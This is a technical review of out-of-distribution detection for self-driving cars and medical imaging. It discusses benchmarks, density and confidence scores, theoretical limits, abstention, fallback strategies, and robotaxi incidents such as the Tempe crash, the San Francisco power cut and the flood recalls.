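Benchmarks for this task use FPR95, with pixels of unknown objects as the positive class, and *average precision* (AP). Precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to unknown objects, and AP averages it over thresholds that catch increasing shares of the unknown-object pixels. The table compares SAFe with an earlier method, RbA, on two benchmarks. In the ISSU rows, both methods were trained on Cityscapes.

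| Benchmark | SAFe: AP | SAFe: FPR95 | RbA: AP | RbA: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIYC, small obstacles on the road | 95.5 | 0.04 | 95.1 | 0.1 |
| SMIYC, anomalies anywhere | 95.9 | 4.1 | 94.5 | 4.6 |
| ISSU static set, obstacles on the road | 93.8 | 1.7 | 76.1 | 68.9 |
| ISSU static set, anomalies anywhere | 32.1 | 16.9 | 56.4 | 80.7 |

On SMIYC, the two methods look equally good and the problem looks nearly solved. On ISSU, a newer and larger benchmark, RbA has to flag most ordinary pixels to catch 95 percent of the unknown ones. SAFe performs well on obstacles on the road but not on anomalies elsewhere in the scene. In the last row, the two measures rank the methods differently. RbA has the higher AP because the pixels it flags most confidently are more often unknown, while SAFe misses fewer of the hard cases.

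The same conflict appears within SAFe. On one validation set, Lost & Found, steps 4 and 5 together raised AP from 60.4 to 81.3 but also raised FPR95 from 2.5 to 11.0 percent. Delić and colleagues consider this a fair trade, but it may not be for a car, which is most likely to hit the obstacles that are hardest to detect. The method is also too slow for driving, because it takes 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card, and a car at 50 km/h travels 107 metres in that time.

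Other methods use networks trained on images together with text. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) raised AP on Lost & Found from 46.0 to 69.5. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reached 75.0 without additional training, but its best result relied on written prompts for out-of-distribution objects. Such prompts help most with objects that somebody has thought to describe, so they are as much a tool for corner cases as for unexpected cases.

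### Fog, rain and foreign streets

A change of weather affects the whole image, so one score per image may be enough to detect it. Schmidt and colleagues tested this with U3HS, a segmentation network that they trained on Cityscapes. They averaged its features over each image and used the resulting list of numbers to compute two scores: a nearest-neighbour score with k = 50 and a density score from a Gaussian mixture, which is a sum of several bell-shaped distributions. They compared these with the simplest alternative, averaging a network's uncertainty over all pixels, which they tried with both U3HS and a second network, Prior2Former.

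| Test images | Density: FPR95 | Density: AUROC | Nearest neighbour: FPR95 | U3HS uncertainty: AUROC | Prior2Former uncertainty: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC (fog, rain, snow, night) | 0.33 | 99.9 | 0.20 | 29.5 | 44.9 |
| A2D2 (another driving dataset) | 0.59 | 99.9 | 0.85 | 37.0 | 18.5 |
| Indian streets | 0.79 | 99.8 | 0.85 | 9.5 | 70.2 |
| Cityscapes with added rain | 4.53 | 99.1 | 5.38 | 44.6 | 49.7 |
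| Cityscapes with added fog | 64.11 | 84.5 | 62.01 | 50.2 | 66.0 |

Schmidt and colleagues don't state which class is positive, but their separate results for three strengths of fog show that it must be the foggy images. The AUROCs for the three strengths average 84.5, exactly the figure for the whole foggy set, so the set evidently contains equal numbers of each. If ordinary images were the positive class, the threshold would depend only on them, and the FPR95 for the whole set would also be the average of the three, or 45 percent. It is actually 64 percent, which means that to catch 95 percent of the foggy images, the detector would also have to flag 64 percent of the clear ones.

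Average uncertainty did worse than chance in seven of its ten tests. Schmidt and colleagues explain that averaging discards information about where in the image the uncertainty lies, and that these networks estimate uncertainty to find small unknown objects. That explains a score near 50 percent, but not U3HS's 9.5 percent. A score so far below chance means U3HS was consistently less uncertain about Indian streets than about the German streets it was trained on. Reversing the score would have given an AUROC of 90.5 percent, but nobody could have known to reverse it without seeing the Indian images.

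The density results raise a different doubt, which is that the detector may be responding partly to a change of camera. The three sets with nearly perfect results come from other projects with other cameras. The two with worse results consist of Cityscapes images with artificial weather, taken with the same camera as the training images. Schmidt and colleagues suggest differing cameras as the likely reason why the rainy set scored lower. The A2D2 result also fits this explanation. They chose A2D2 as an example of a minor change of surroundings and the Indian streets as a major one, yet the detector separated both almost perfectly.

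The detector also found most of the artificial rain and heavy fog, so it responds to more than a change of camera. But its 0.33 percent on ACDC probably overstates how well it would detect bad weather through the camera used for its training images. Testing it on clear-weather pictures from the ACDC camera would show by how much, because if it flags those too, it is largely recognising the camera.

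The results by fog strength, again for the density score, include the accuracy of the two segmentation networks. Accuracy here is the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes.

| Fog strength | FPR95 | AUROC | Accuracy, Prior2Former | Accuracy, U3HS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 84.3 | 67.8 | 75.8 | 58.8 |
| 0.01 | 44.8 | 87.2 | 73.6 | 56.2 |
| 0.02 | 7.0 | 98.5 | 68.5 | 51.9 |

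These figures support Schmidt and colleagues' conclusion that the light fog their detector misses reduces performance only slightly. Each network's score fell by just two or three points between the lightest fog and the next level.

A second experiment weakens that conclusion. Schmidt and colleagues added the same fog to Lost & Found, whose images show small objects lying on the road, and measured how well the networks found those objects. With U3HS, the lightest fog raised the FPR95 from 26 to 45 percent, and thicker fog did not raise it further. With Prior2Former, fog made almost no difference. The density score barely detected the lightest fog, with an FPR95 of 92 percent. Light fog can therefore go undetected and make a network worse at finding unfamiliar objects, even when its accuracy on familiar classes barely changes.

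### Features that leave out the difference

A score computed from a network's features can only reflect differences that those features capture, and a network learns only the features its training required. The National Academies conclude that if a new kind of object differs from familiar ones only in a way that never varied in training, its features will resemble theirs and the detector will be unable to distinguish them.

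Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95 percent accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. The features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, because the training task did not require the network to distinguish the two. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 54 percent.

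They argue more broadly that the usual scores measure something related to, but different from, whether an input comes from a different distribution. Feature scores measure whether the features are far from those seen in training, and confidence scores measure whether the model is unsure which of its labels to choose. A classifier that must pick one label will be unsure about an ordinary photograph of a desk that shows both a keyboard and a mouse. When Li and colleagues used confidence scores to separate such multi-label ImageNet photographs from images of unknown classes, the AUROC was only about 60 percent. Confidence-type scores also failed to flag many unfamiliar images. At thresholds that accepted 95 percent of ordinary images, they accepted more than 60 percent of the unfamiliar ones, on average over 14 networks.

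To find out how much of the failure is unavoidable, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a simple classifier, on labelled features from both ordinary and unfamiliar inputs. Other detectors using the same features shouldn't be expected to separate inputs that the oracle can't. Even with features from a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle had an error of more than 5 percent on a hard test set. Most real detectors did much worse because they gave weight to irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful feature directions improved the Mahalanobis distance detector by over ten percentage points on average, but those directions were different for each kind of unfamiliar image, so a team would have to know which kind it was looking for.

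Common ways to improve detection have drawbacks. One is to add an "anything else" class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network then classified bottles and cans as "anything else", but not hamsters or mice. Another method, outlier exposure, trains the network to give low-confidence predictions on a large collection of miscellaneous images. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, it gave the best result on CIFAR-10's near out-of-distribution sets, with an AUROC of 94.8 percent. But Li and colleagues found that it cut accuracy by over 10 percent on familiar objects in altered conditions.

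Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, independently reaches a similar conclusion. Across 19 settings with documents, text and photographs, a classifier with access to labelled unfamiliar examples separated them from familiar ones with AUROCs between 87 and 100 percent, and no detector without such labels matched it. The title overstates the gap, though, since a plain Mahalanobis distance reached 93.7 percent on one class of office memos, compared with 98.5 percent with labels. The gap was larger in the hardest text setting, where detectors without labels reached at most 60 percent, compared with 88 percent with labels.

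Li and colleagues are right that these scores measure something other than novelty, but they can still be a useful proxy for it. AUROCs around 90 percent on far test sets show that unusual inputs often produce unusual features. The practical response is to use features that capture more information about the input. Delić and colleagues applied the same density method to two networks of the same design. AP on road anomalies was 51.9 with the network trained to classify ImageNet and 68.7 with the one trained on varied images without labels. The National Academies' caveat still applies, because nobody can guarantee that the extra images vary in every way that will matter.

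### High likelihood for unfamiliar images

A detector that flags images to which a generative model gives a low likelihood can also fail, even though the model learns the distribution of whole images instead of the differences between classes. This happens with flows fitted to pixels, as already described, and *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) found the same fault in other kinds of generative model. Models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to photographs of the kind they were trained on.

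One reason likelihood-based generative models can fail to detect out-of-distribution images is that some of those images are simple. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that simple images always received the highest likelihoods and complex ones tended to receive the lowest, and it proposes a correction for complexity. Without this correction, a model could assign a higher likelihood to an empty grey frame than to any street scene.

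*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) offers a second explanation, that the most probable inputs need not be typical. For example, a bell-shaped distribution in 1,000 dimensions with a standard deviation of 1 in each has its highest density at the centre, yet practically every sample lies about √1,000 ≈ 32 units away, because there is far more volume at that distance. A point at the exact centre therefore has the highest possible likelihood but would be a very unusual sample. Nalisnick and colleagues instead test whether an input's likelihood is close to the usual value, which worked in several of the cases where testing for high likelihood had failed.

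Even the true density of the ordinary inputs is not the ideal score for detecting unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues illustrate this with ordinary and unfamiliar inputs that follow bell curves centred at 0 and 2, both with standard deviation 1. Scoring by the true density of the ordinary inputs ranks inputs by their distance from 0 and gives an AUROC of 86 percent. A wrong model centred at minus infinity treats larger inputs as more unfamiliar and gives 92 percent, the best possible. But if the unfamiliar inputs were centred at −2, the wrong model's AUROC would drop to 8 percent, while the true density would still give 86 percent. The best score depends on where the unfamiliar inputs are, which nobody knows for unexpected cases.

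### Limits that theory sets

Mathematicians have studied when any algorithm could succeed at OOD detection. They call the task *learnable* if some algorithm, given only ordinary examples, gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable error as the number of examples grows. The same algorithm must do this for every combination of ordinary and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that detection cannot be learned if the distributions may be anything. One obstacle is overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If a bus and an aircraft far down the road both appear as the same pale smudge, no score can separate them. The paper also shows that detection can be unlearnable even without overlap, but that it is learnable under some conditions, for example when the unfamiliar images clearly differ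 from the ordinary ones in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, confirm that a lack of overlap between ordinary and unfamiliar inputs is not enough to make detection learnable. Any finite set of examples has gaps, and unfamiliar inputs could lie in them. Detection becomes learnable if every unfamiliar input is at least some known distance τ from every ordinary one. The algorithm then accepts an input only if it is less than τ from a training example. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples fill in the ordinary region.

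The theorem is encouraging for test sets far from the training data, but much less so for driving. The number of examples needed to fill a region grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, and images have very many dimensions. Until the region is full, the algorithm raises false alarms on in-domain inputs from the parts with few examples, where corner cases are.

### Wrong predictions and unfamiliar inputs

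*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that a safety monitor should reject inputs on which the model is wrong, whether or not they are unlike the training data. If f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) is the correct one, the ideal monitor raises an alarm exactly when f(x) ≠ Ω(x).

Detecting unfamiliar inputs differs from detecting a network's errors, because a network can be right about unfamiliar inputs and wrong about familiar ones. When Guérin and colleagues doubled the brightness of CIFAR-10 test images, a network's accuracy fell from 94 to 80 percent. A monitor that rejected every brightened image as unfamiliar and accepted every original would discard four correct answers for every wrong one, and would still miss the network's errors on 6 percent of the originals.

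Guérin and colleagues tested two networks on 27 combinations of ordinary and unfamiliar data: nine with new classes, nine with altered images such as blurred ones, and nine with images that an attacker had manipulated. They first simulated a perfect OOD detector, using the known labels. In the 18 experiments with new classes, nine per network, this detector missed a median of more than 7 percent of the network's errors, all of them on ordinary images. On altered images it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers. They then compared six real monitors and found that these ranked differently on OOD detection than on errors caught.

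Their figure of 7 percent greatly overstates the value of OOD detection on a road, because it comes from test sets with very many unfamiliar images. Suppose a model sees a million frames, of which ten are unexpected, and errs on those ten and on 1 percent of the rest. A perfect OOD detector would catch 10 of about 10,010 errors, or about 0.1 percent.

Guérin and colleagues also suggest building a monitor without the training images that the model gets wrong, so that the monitor doesn't learn to treat them as safe. For one simple monitor, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75 to 77 percent, with almost no loss of precision.

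Later work has partly moved in their direction. Zhang and colleagues added a test in which a blurred or restyled picture of a known class counts as ordinary, and every method did much worse on it. Li and colleagues advise teams to make models work under mild changes of appearance instead of flagging them. This is good advice for corner cases, where a correct answer exists and the model can learn it. It helps less with an input such as an aircraft when every answer on the model's fixed list is wrong. Detecting the unfamiliar input is then the same as detecting the error, and a team has no past errors to help it predict the next one. For this reason, Guérin and colleagues recommend keeping unfamiliar inputs in the tests.

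### False alarms in a million frames

Neither AUROC nor FPR95 takes account of how rare unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose again that ten frames in a million are unexpected, and that a detector catches 95 percent of them while flagging 5 percent of ordinary frames:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected frames | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Ordinary frames | about 50,000 | about 950,000 | 999,990 |

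Only about one alarm in 5,300 is real. At 30 frames per second, a million frames is a little over nine hours of driving, and the car would get three false alarms every two seconds. The density score's FPR95 of 0.33 percent on ACDC would still produce 3,300 false alarms for every nine or ten true ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about one ordinary frame in 105,000.

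Requiring an alarm to last for several frames would remove brief flickers. It would do nothing about a cause that persists, such as rain.

### Corner cases among the false alarms

Suppose that corner cases make up 1 percent of the ordinary frames and that the detector flags 60 percent of them. That gives 6,000 of the 50,000 false alarms, or 12 percent, from 1 percent of the frames. In general,

share of false alarms / share of ordinary frames = the group's alarm rate / the overall alarm rate

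which is 60/5 = 12 in this example. The 60 percent is an assumption, but there is good reason to expect a high figure. Density and nearest-neighbour scores rise where training examples are scarce, and corner cases are scarce by definition. Confidence scores rise where the model is unsure, which it often is about inputs it has rarely seen. On a wet night, a detector like that of Schmidt and colleagues could raise an alarm on nearly every frame, and one more alarm for an aircraft would not stand out.

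A detector may also flag people who are valid inputs but have few training examples, such as a pedestrian in a wheelchair or a patient with a rare disease. If a hospital's software refers flagged images to a specialist, patients from rare groups will probably wait for that specialist more often than others. The referral protects them if the software would have been wrong and the specialist is quick, but it harms them if the wait is long or if staff have learned to dismiss the alarm because it is almost always false. An overall alarm rate of 5 percent doesn't show whether some groups are flagged more often, just as overall accuracy doesn't show whether a model performs poorly on a subgroup.

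None of these studies measured false alarms by patient group, but Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, provide related evidence. They asked how much a detector's score for an image would change if its developers had happened to collect a different sample of training images. For a class c with n_c images, the typical change is roughly

σ / √n_c

where σ is the spread of the class's features in the direction of the new image. They tested the formula on a collection of skin lesions with seven classes, the rarest with 80 images and the most common with 4,693. If the spread is equal, the scores of images assigned to the rarest class are √(4,693/80) ≈ 7.7 times as unstable. Close to the threshold, whether such a patient's image sets off an alarm is then largely a matter of which other patients the hospital happened to photograph.

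The instability can cause both missed and false alarms, so raising the threshold for rare classes would not fix it. More examples would reduce it, since having four times as many images halves the typical change. Collecting more data on a rare group therefore improves both the detector and the model it monitors.

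## Acting safely when the input is unfamiliar

Detecting an unfamiliar input makes a system safer only if the system then does something better than carrying on, called a *fallback*. Software that reads X-rays has an easy fallback, which is to leave the image to a doctor. A moving car needs a different one, because if it simply declined to act, it would keep rolling towards whatever it failed to recognise. Each of the usual fallbacks for a car depends on something that may be unavailable.

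| Response | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Decline to predict | A person or another system that can decide instead | Nobody is available, or the decision can't wait |
| Slow down and look again | Distance, time, and sensors that see better close up | The object stays unrecognisable |
| Stop in a safe place | A safe place, and perception good enough to reach it | The car blocks traffic or pulls over into another hazard |
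| Ask a remote person | A working connection and a free, well-informed helper | The answer comes late or is wrong |
| Stop operating outside the ODD | A reliable way to tell that conditions have left the ODD | The warning comes after the hazard |

### Slowing down, stopping and leaving the domain

Slowing down is often the best first response because it reduces both danger and uncertainty. The National Academies give the example of an object 100 metres ahead that the vision system can't identify. The car should slow down and move closer, which may let it recognise the object, and at night it could turn up its headlights. If the object is new and looks able to move, the car should give it a very wide margin. Slowing from 50 to 25 km/h gives the car about 14 seconds instead of 7 before it reaches the object, and cuts its braking distance to a quarter.

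The car also needs a rule for when to slow down. If p is the probability that the object is something it must not hit, it should slow down when

p · (cost of a collision) > (cost of slowing down needlessly)

If hitting a person is 10,000 times as bad as slowing down needlessly, the car should slow down whenever the model gives an object more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a person. This works only if the probabilities are *calibrated*, so that of all the objects the model gives a 1 percent chance of being a person, 1 percent are people. Developers calibrate a model on data that resemble what it will meet after release, but they can't get such data for unexpected cases. If a detector raises several false alarms a second, the car also can't brake hard at every alarm, but it can slow slightly at a weak one and brake harder as the evidence builds.

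Stopping removes the risk that a self-driving car will drive into something, but another driver may hit the stopped car, or it may block someone's way. In March 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Austin blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

Detecting when a system has left its ODD should be simpler, since the company defined the conditions itself. A system meant for daylight and good weather can check its position by satellite and use its cameras to measure the light and detect fog. But the National Academies warn that if a machine-learning model makes these checks, it will make mistakes about the domain too. They advise training it on examples of every way conditions could leave the domain, so that the examples surround the domain, and then finding a threshold that detects nearly all departures without too many false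 alarms.

### A theory of declining to answer

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, work out how well a classifier can do if it may decline to answer at a price. A wrong answer costs 1 and an abstention costs a smaller fixed amount, α. The training inputs come from a distribution P and the test inputs from a distribution Q, which may produce kinds of input that P never does. The algorithm receives n labelled training examples and n unlabelled test inputs, and works as follows:

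1. Train an ordinary classifier h that fits all the training labels.
2. Consider every other rule g, in a chosen family of rules, that also fits all of them. Any of these might be the correct one.
3. Give each test input xᵢ a probability of abstaining, aᵢ, so as to keep the average cost as low as possible under the least favourable g:

min over a, max over g, of (1/n) · Σ [ aᵢ α + (1 − aᵢ) · 1{g(xᵢ) ≠ h(xᵢ)} ]

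The last factor is 1 if g and h disagree about the input and 0 if they agree. The algorithm can compute all of this without knowing P, Q or the correct rule.

The algorithm doesn't abstain just because an input is unfamiliar. If every rule that fits the training data gives the same answer for that input, the algorithm gives that answer. It also doesn't abstain on every input where the rules disagree, because for some families of rules that would mean abstaining on every test input, even when P and Q are the same.

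The guarantee for yes-or-no questions is

expected cost ≤ α · |P − Q| + 2d · log₂(3n) / n

where |P − Q| measures how little the two distributions overlap, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they share nothing, and d measures how flexible the family of rules is. Suppose that 10 percent of the test inputs are of kinds missing from the training data, which otherwise match the test inputs, and that α = 0.1, d = 10 and n = 100,000. The first term is 0.01 and the second about 0.0036, so the average cost is at most 0.0136. A classifier that always answers could be wrong about every input of the missing kinds, at a cost of 0.1. This does not contradict the proofs that no algorithm can learn OOD detection in general, because the algorithm never has to say which inputs are unfamiliar. It only has to keep the total cost down.

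The assumptions are demanding. The training labels must contain no errors, and one fixed rule from the chosen family must give the correct answer for all inputs, old and new. No such rule exists for a detector whose list of classes doesn't include aircraft, although one might if the question were only whether the road ahead is clear. The algorithm also needs the unlabelled test inputs, and Kalai and Kanade cite a proof from the earlier work they build on that no method can manage without them. A fleet of cars can supply plenty of unlabelled images, but modern neural networks are so flexible that d can be many times larger than n. The second term is then greater than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

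Even when the guarantee is meaningful, it limits only the average error. In the example, the second term alone allows about 360 errors in 100,000 test inputs. If ten of those inputs showed an aircraft on the road, the classifier could get all ten wrong and still stay within the bound.

Kalai and Kanade warn that abstaining can spare people from a poorly represented group some wrong answers, but can also treat them unfairly, and does not excuse a failure to collect representative data. The bound supports this warning, because more examples of the groups already in the training data shrink only the second term, and the first shrinks only when P comes closer to Q. A hospital that leaves a group of patients out of its data therefore incurs the loss α for each of them for as long as the group is missing, and the patients bear that loss by waiting.

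### Avoiding things without recognising them

A car can brake for an aircraft without recognizing it, as long as it detects something solid in the way. A lidar, or laser scanner, measures the distance to an object by timing how long a pulse of light takes to reflect back. Software can divide the space around the car into small cells and mark a cell as occupied when pulses return from it. The car then brakes for any group of occupied cells in its path that stands higher than, say, a kerb. This method doesn't use class labels, so an aircraft is no harder to handle than a bus.

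Such a design has its own errors. It may brake for steam or a drifting plastic bag, and it can miss hazards that don't stick up, such as a hole, ice or a sheet of water. Occupied cells also don't show where an object is about to move or what it means. A car that avoids every solid object would still drive past a road worker holding a stop sign if it had room.

Adding sensors that fail in different ways covers some of these gaps. Cameras capture colour and writing but need light. Lidar works in the dark but loses range in fog and spray. Radar works in darkness, fog and spray and measures speed directly, but gives only a coarse outline. Assuming that sensors fail independently can overstate the benefit of combining them. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one obstacle in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would miss the same obstacle one time in a million. But if all the misses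 happen in heavy rain, which makes up 1 percent of driving, each sensor misses 10 percent of obstacles in the rain. Even if the misses are independent within the rain, both sensors miss 1 percent of obstacles there, or one in 10,000 over all driving, which is a hundred times the first estimate.

The death in Tempe in 2018 happened although the sensors had found the obstacle. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* describes a dry road with street lighting, just before ten at night. The Uber test car combined radar, lidar and a camera. It detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to the investigation report that Bus & Motorcoach News quotes. The software did not expect anyone to cross outside a crosswalk, as Smart Cities Dive reports.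 *Blind Spot*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, fills in the last seconds:

| Time before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| From 5.6 s | Changed its label for her several times, and restarted its tracking of her with each new label |
| 1.5 s | Planned to swerve round her, treating her as a stationary object partly in the lane |
| Just after | Classified her as a moving bicycle on a collision course and dropped the plan |
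| 1.2 s | Began to slow down gently from 40 mph |
| 0.2 s | Alerted the safety driver |

Restarting the tracking caused most of the harm. The system needed several consecutive positions to detect that she was moving into the car's path, but it discarded the earlier ones whenever it reclassified her. A system that tracked her simply as an object would have kept them.

At 40 mph a car covers about 21 metres in 1.2 seconds, and firm braking on a dry road (7 m/s²) takes about 23 metres to stop it. With 1.2 seconds left, it was slightly too late to avoid the pedestrian, but full braking could have cut the speed at impact to roughly 10 mph. Uber's developers had disabled emergency braking and steering because these behaved erratically, and engineers are likely to switch off any fallback that produces too many false alarms.

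They left the task to a human driver, who was looking down towards her phone. Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one, and the unit running the tests had no formal safety plan, according to Fortune (2019). Uber later told the NTSB that its new software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact.

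This was a corner case, and the software should have slowed the car for an object in or near its path while still uncertain about the object.

### Making fewer inputs unfamiliar

Developers can also try to shrink the set of inputs that need a fallback, for example by starting with a network pretrained on a huge and varied collection of images. Its features capture more differences than it would learn from driving footage alone. Broader pretraining clearly improved the road-anomaly detector of Delić and colleagues, described earlier, but Li and colleagues found that even the features of a very large pretrained network don't fully separate unfamiliar images from ordinary ones.

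A more ambitious approach uses a vision-language model to reason about the scene. Ed Olson, who runs the self-driving company May Mobility, argues for reasoning in an interview with Tech Brew. He thinks general vision software handles odd objects fairly well, such as a disco ball that someone is carrying down the street, but that odd human behaviour is harder. Collecting every case doesn't work because new ones keep arriving. A 16-year-old with six hours of driving lessons can handle unfamiliar situations by thinking them through, and Olson expects a car that understands how people behave to need far less data than one that memorises. Jeremy Carlson, an analyst at S&P Global Mobility, makes a similar argument and points to Alpamayo, a set of driving models, simulation tools and datasets that NVIDIA announced in January 2026.

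The argument is strongest for new combinations of familiar things. A model that can work out that the worker is holding the stop sign, and why, is more likely to stay stopped than one that has only learned to stop and then go. The comparison with a teenager is less convincing, because a teenager has spent 16 years watching people before the first driving lesson. Neither Olson nor Carlson gives error rates with and without reasoning, which one would need to judge how much it helps.

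Reasoning also has drawbacks. It takes time, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres every second. A model can produce a sensible explanation and then steer in a way that doesn't follow from it, so developers have to check the driving as well as the text. An input that the model confidently misreads may also never trigger reasoning.

### Four conditions for remote assistance

Robotaxi companies already use human reasoning for difficult scenes, by sending them to people in an office. Koopman, in his 2026 essay on edge cases, considers this an admission that the companies can't train for the whole long tail. He rejects the idea that the helpers merely offer optional advice, since they decide such things as whether a traffic light is red. For the arrangement to be safe, Koopman says, four things have to go right:

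- *The car knows when to ask.* This is the detection problem again, and Koopman regards it as far from solved because machine learning tends to be overconfident about inputs it was not trained on.
- *The helper understands the scene.* A live picture may not be enough. The helper may need to look back at whether a person on the ground tripped or the car struck them, or whether there was a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile earlier.
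- *The helper has the time and control to act.* Understanding a complicated scene can take tens of seconds or longer while the traffic keeps moving, and company policy may not allow the helper to move the car.
- *The helper's mistakes do limited damage.* If the helper says that a red light is green, the car has no way to find out in time. Training, qualification and monitoring have to keep such errors rare.

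A Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus after a remote employee gave it a wrong answer, so it met the first condition but not the last.

Koopman adds that every automated vehicle incident in the news is a failure of one of the four conditions. That is true, but only because the first condition is so broad. Any car that makes a mistake by itself could have asked for help first. The other three are more useful because they identify faults that a company can fix without improving the car's software.

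### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But sometimes a car sends a request for a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time so many requests arrived together that a backlog formed, and cars waited at junctions for answers.

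At least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters going to two fires, one of them at the substation. Staff or emergency workers had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. City officials called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes. A state law has since required companies to connect such calls to a person within 30 seconds.

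SFCTA and KQED both report that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo's data include 1,593 stoppages and that just over 800 Waymo cars entered the affected area, so some must have stopped more than once.

KQED reports that Waymo had 70 remote assistants for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43. This can be plenty on a normal day. Suppose all 70 are on duty, each request takes a minute to answer, and each car sends one request an hour. About 50 requests then arrive each minute. If the cars need help independently of one another, that number varies by about √50 ≈ 7 from minute to minute, so 70 assistants can nearly always keep up.

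Now suppose that a power cut makes 800 of the cars ask for help after every five minutes of driving. The wait for an answer grows to about 14 minutes, and at any moment three quarters of those 800 cars are standing still. These rates are invented, but they show how a small change in each car's behaviour can bring much of a fleet to a halt if all the cars change at once. A Waymo manager told the city that the company can add assistants as demand rises, but it evidently didn't add enough that evening.

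Failures in a fleet of autonomous cars are not independent. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, an excerpt from the 2019 paper by Koopman, Kane and Black, lists events that can affect many cars at the same time, including floods, wildfires, Halloween costumes, the change to summer time and coordinated attacks by hackers. The cars also run the same software, so they share its defects. A human driver who is confused by a dark junction holds up only that junction, but a fleet with the same problem can hold up hundreds at once.

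A shared event can also disable the fallback. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that this power cut took out mobile phone networks as well as traffic lights. Cars that lose their connection can't ask for help, however many assistants are waiting. Some robotaxis were also blocking others, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, so an assistant who dealt with each car separately might free them in the wrong order.

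In Kalai and Kanade's terms, α, the harm from abstaining, was not fixed. It is small when one car waits at a junction and annoys a few drivers, but when hundreds wait, each makes the others' wait more harmful, and α may exceed the harm from the errors that the checks were meant to prevent.

Waymo had prepared for the corner case of a single dark traffic light, but not for the new combination of thousands of dark lights and one small group of helpers. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the incident an "operational management failure". That seems right. The cars had no way to carry on or clear the junction when the helpers did not answer, and Waymo did not decide early to take the fleet off the road. It let trips in progress continue and suspended service only after the electricity company's forecasts for restoring power had proved too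 optimistic.

Waymo has since begun telling its cars when there is a regional power cut, so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should shorten the queue in the next power cut, but it also removes some of the checks, which presumably caught an occasional mistake. An earthquake would add debris, damaged roads and lost connections, so the cars would face different problems. Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that the companies can handle an earthquake too.

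### Robotaxis in flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove in. Waymo reported this in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers the recall of 3,791 vehicles because on faster roads they "may slow but not stop" when they detect such water. This appears to be the San Antonio incident that Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* describes, in which the water swept an empty car into a creek.

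The car detected the water and slowed down, which is the first step that the National Academies recommend. But slowing down is useful only if the car will stop when a closer look doesn't show that it is safe to continue. The recall report leaves the cause field blank. The software may have weighed the danger of the water against the real danger of stopping on a fast road, and misjudged which was greater.

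Waymo narrowed the ODD the same day as an interim remedy, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads when and where the flood risk was high. A month later, on 20 May, another empty car drove into a flooded road in Atlanta and got stuck. Carscoops' *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Can’t Stop Diving Into Floods* reports that Waymo relies on National Weather Service alerts and says the rain fell so fast that the car was stuck before any alert went out. Waymo then paused its service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, having already suspended it in San Antonio.

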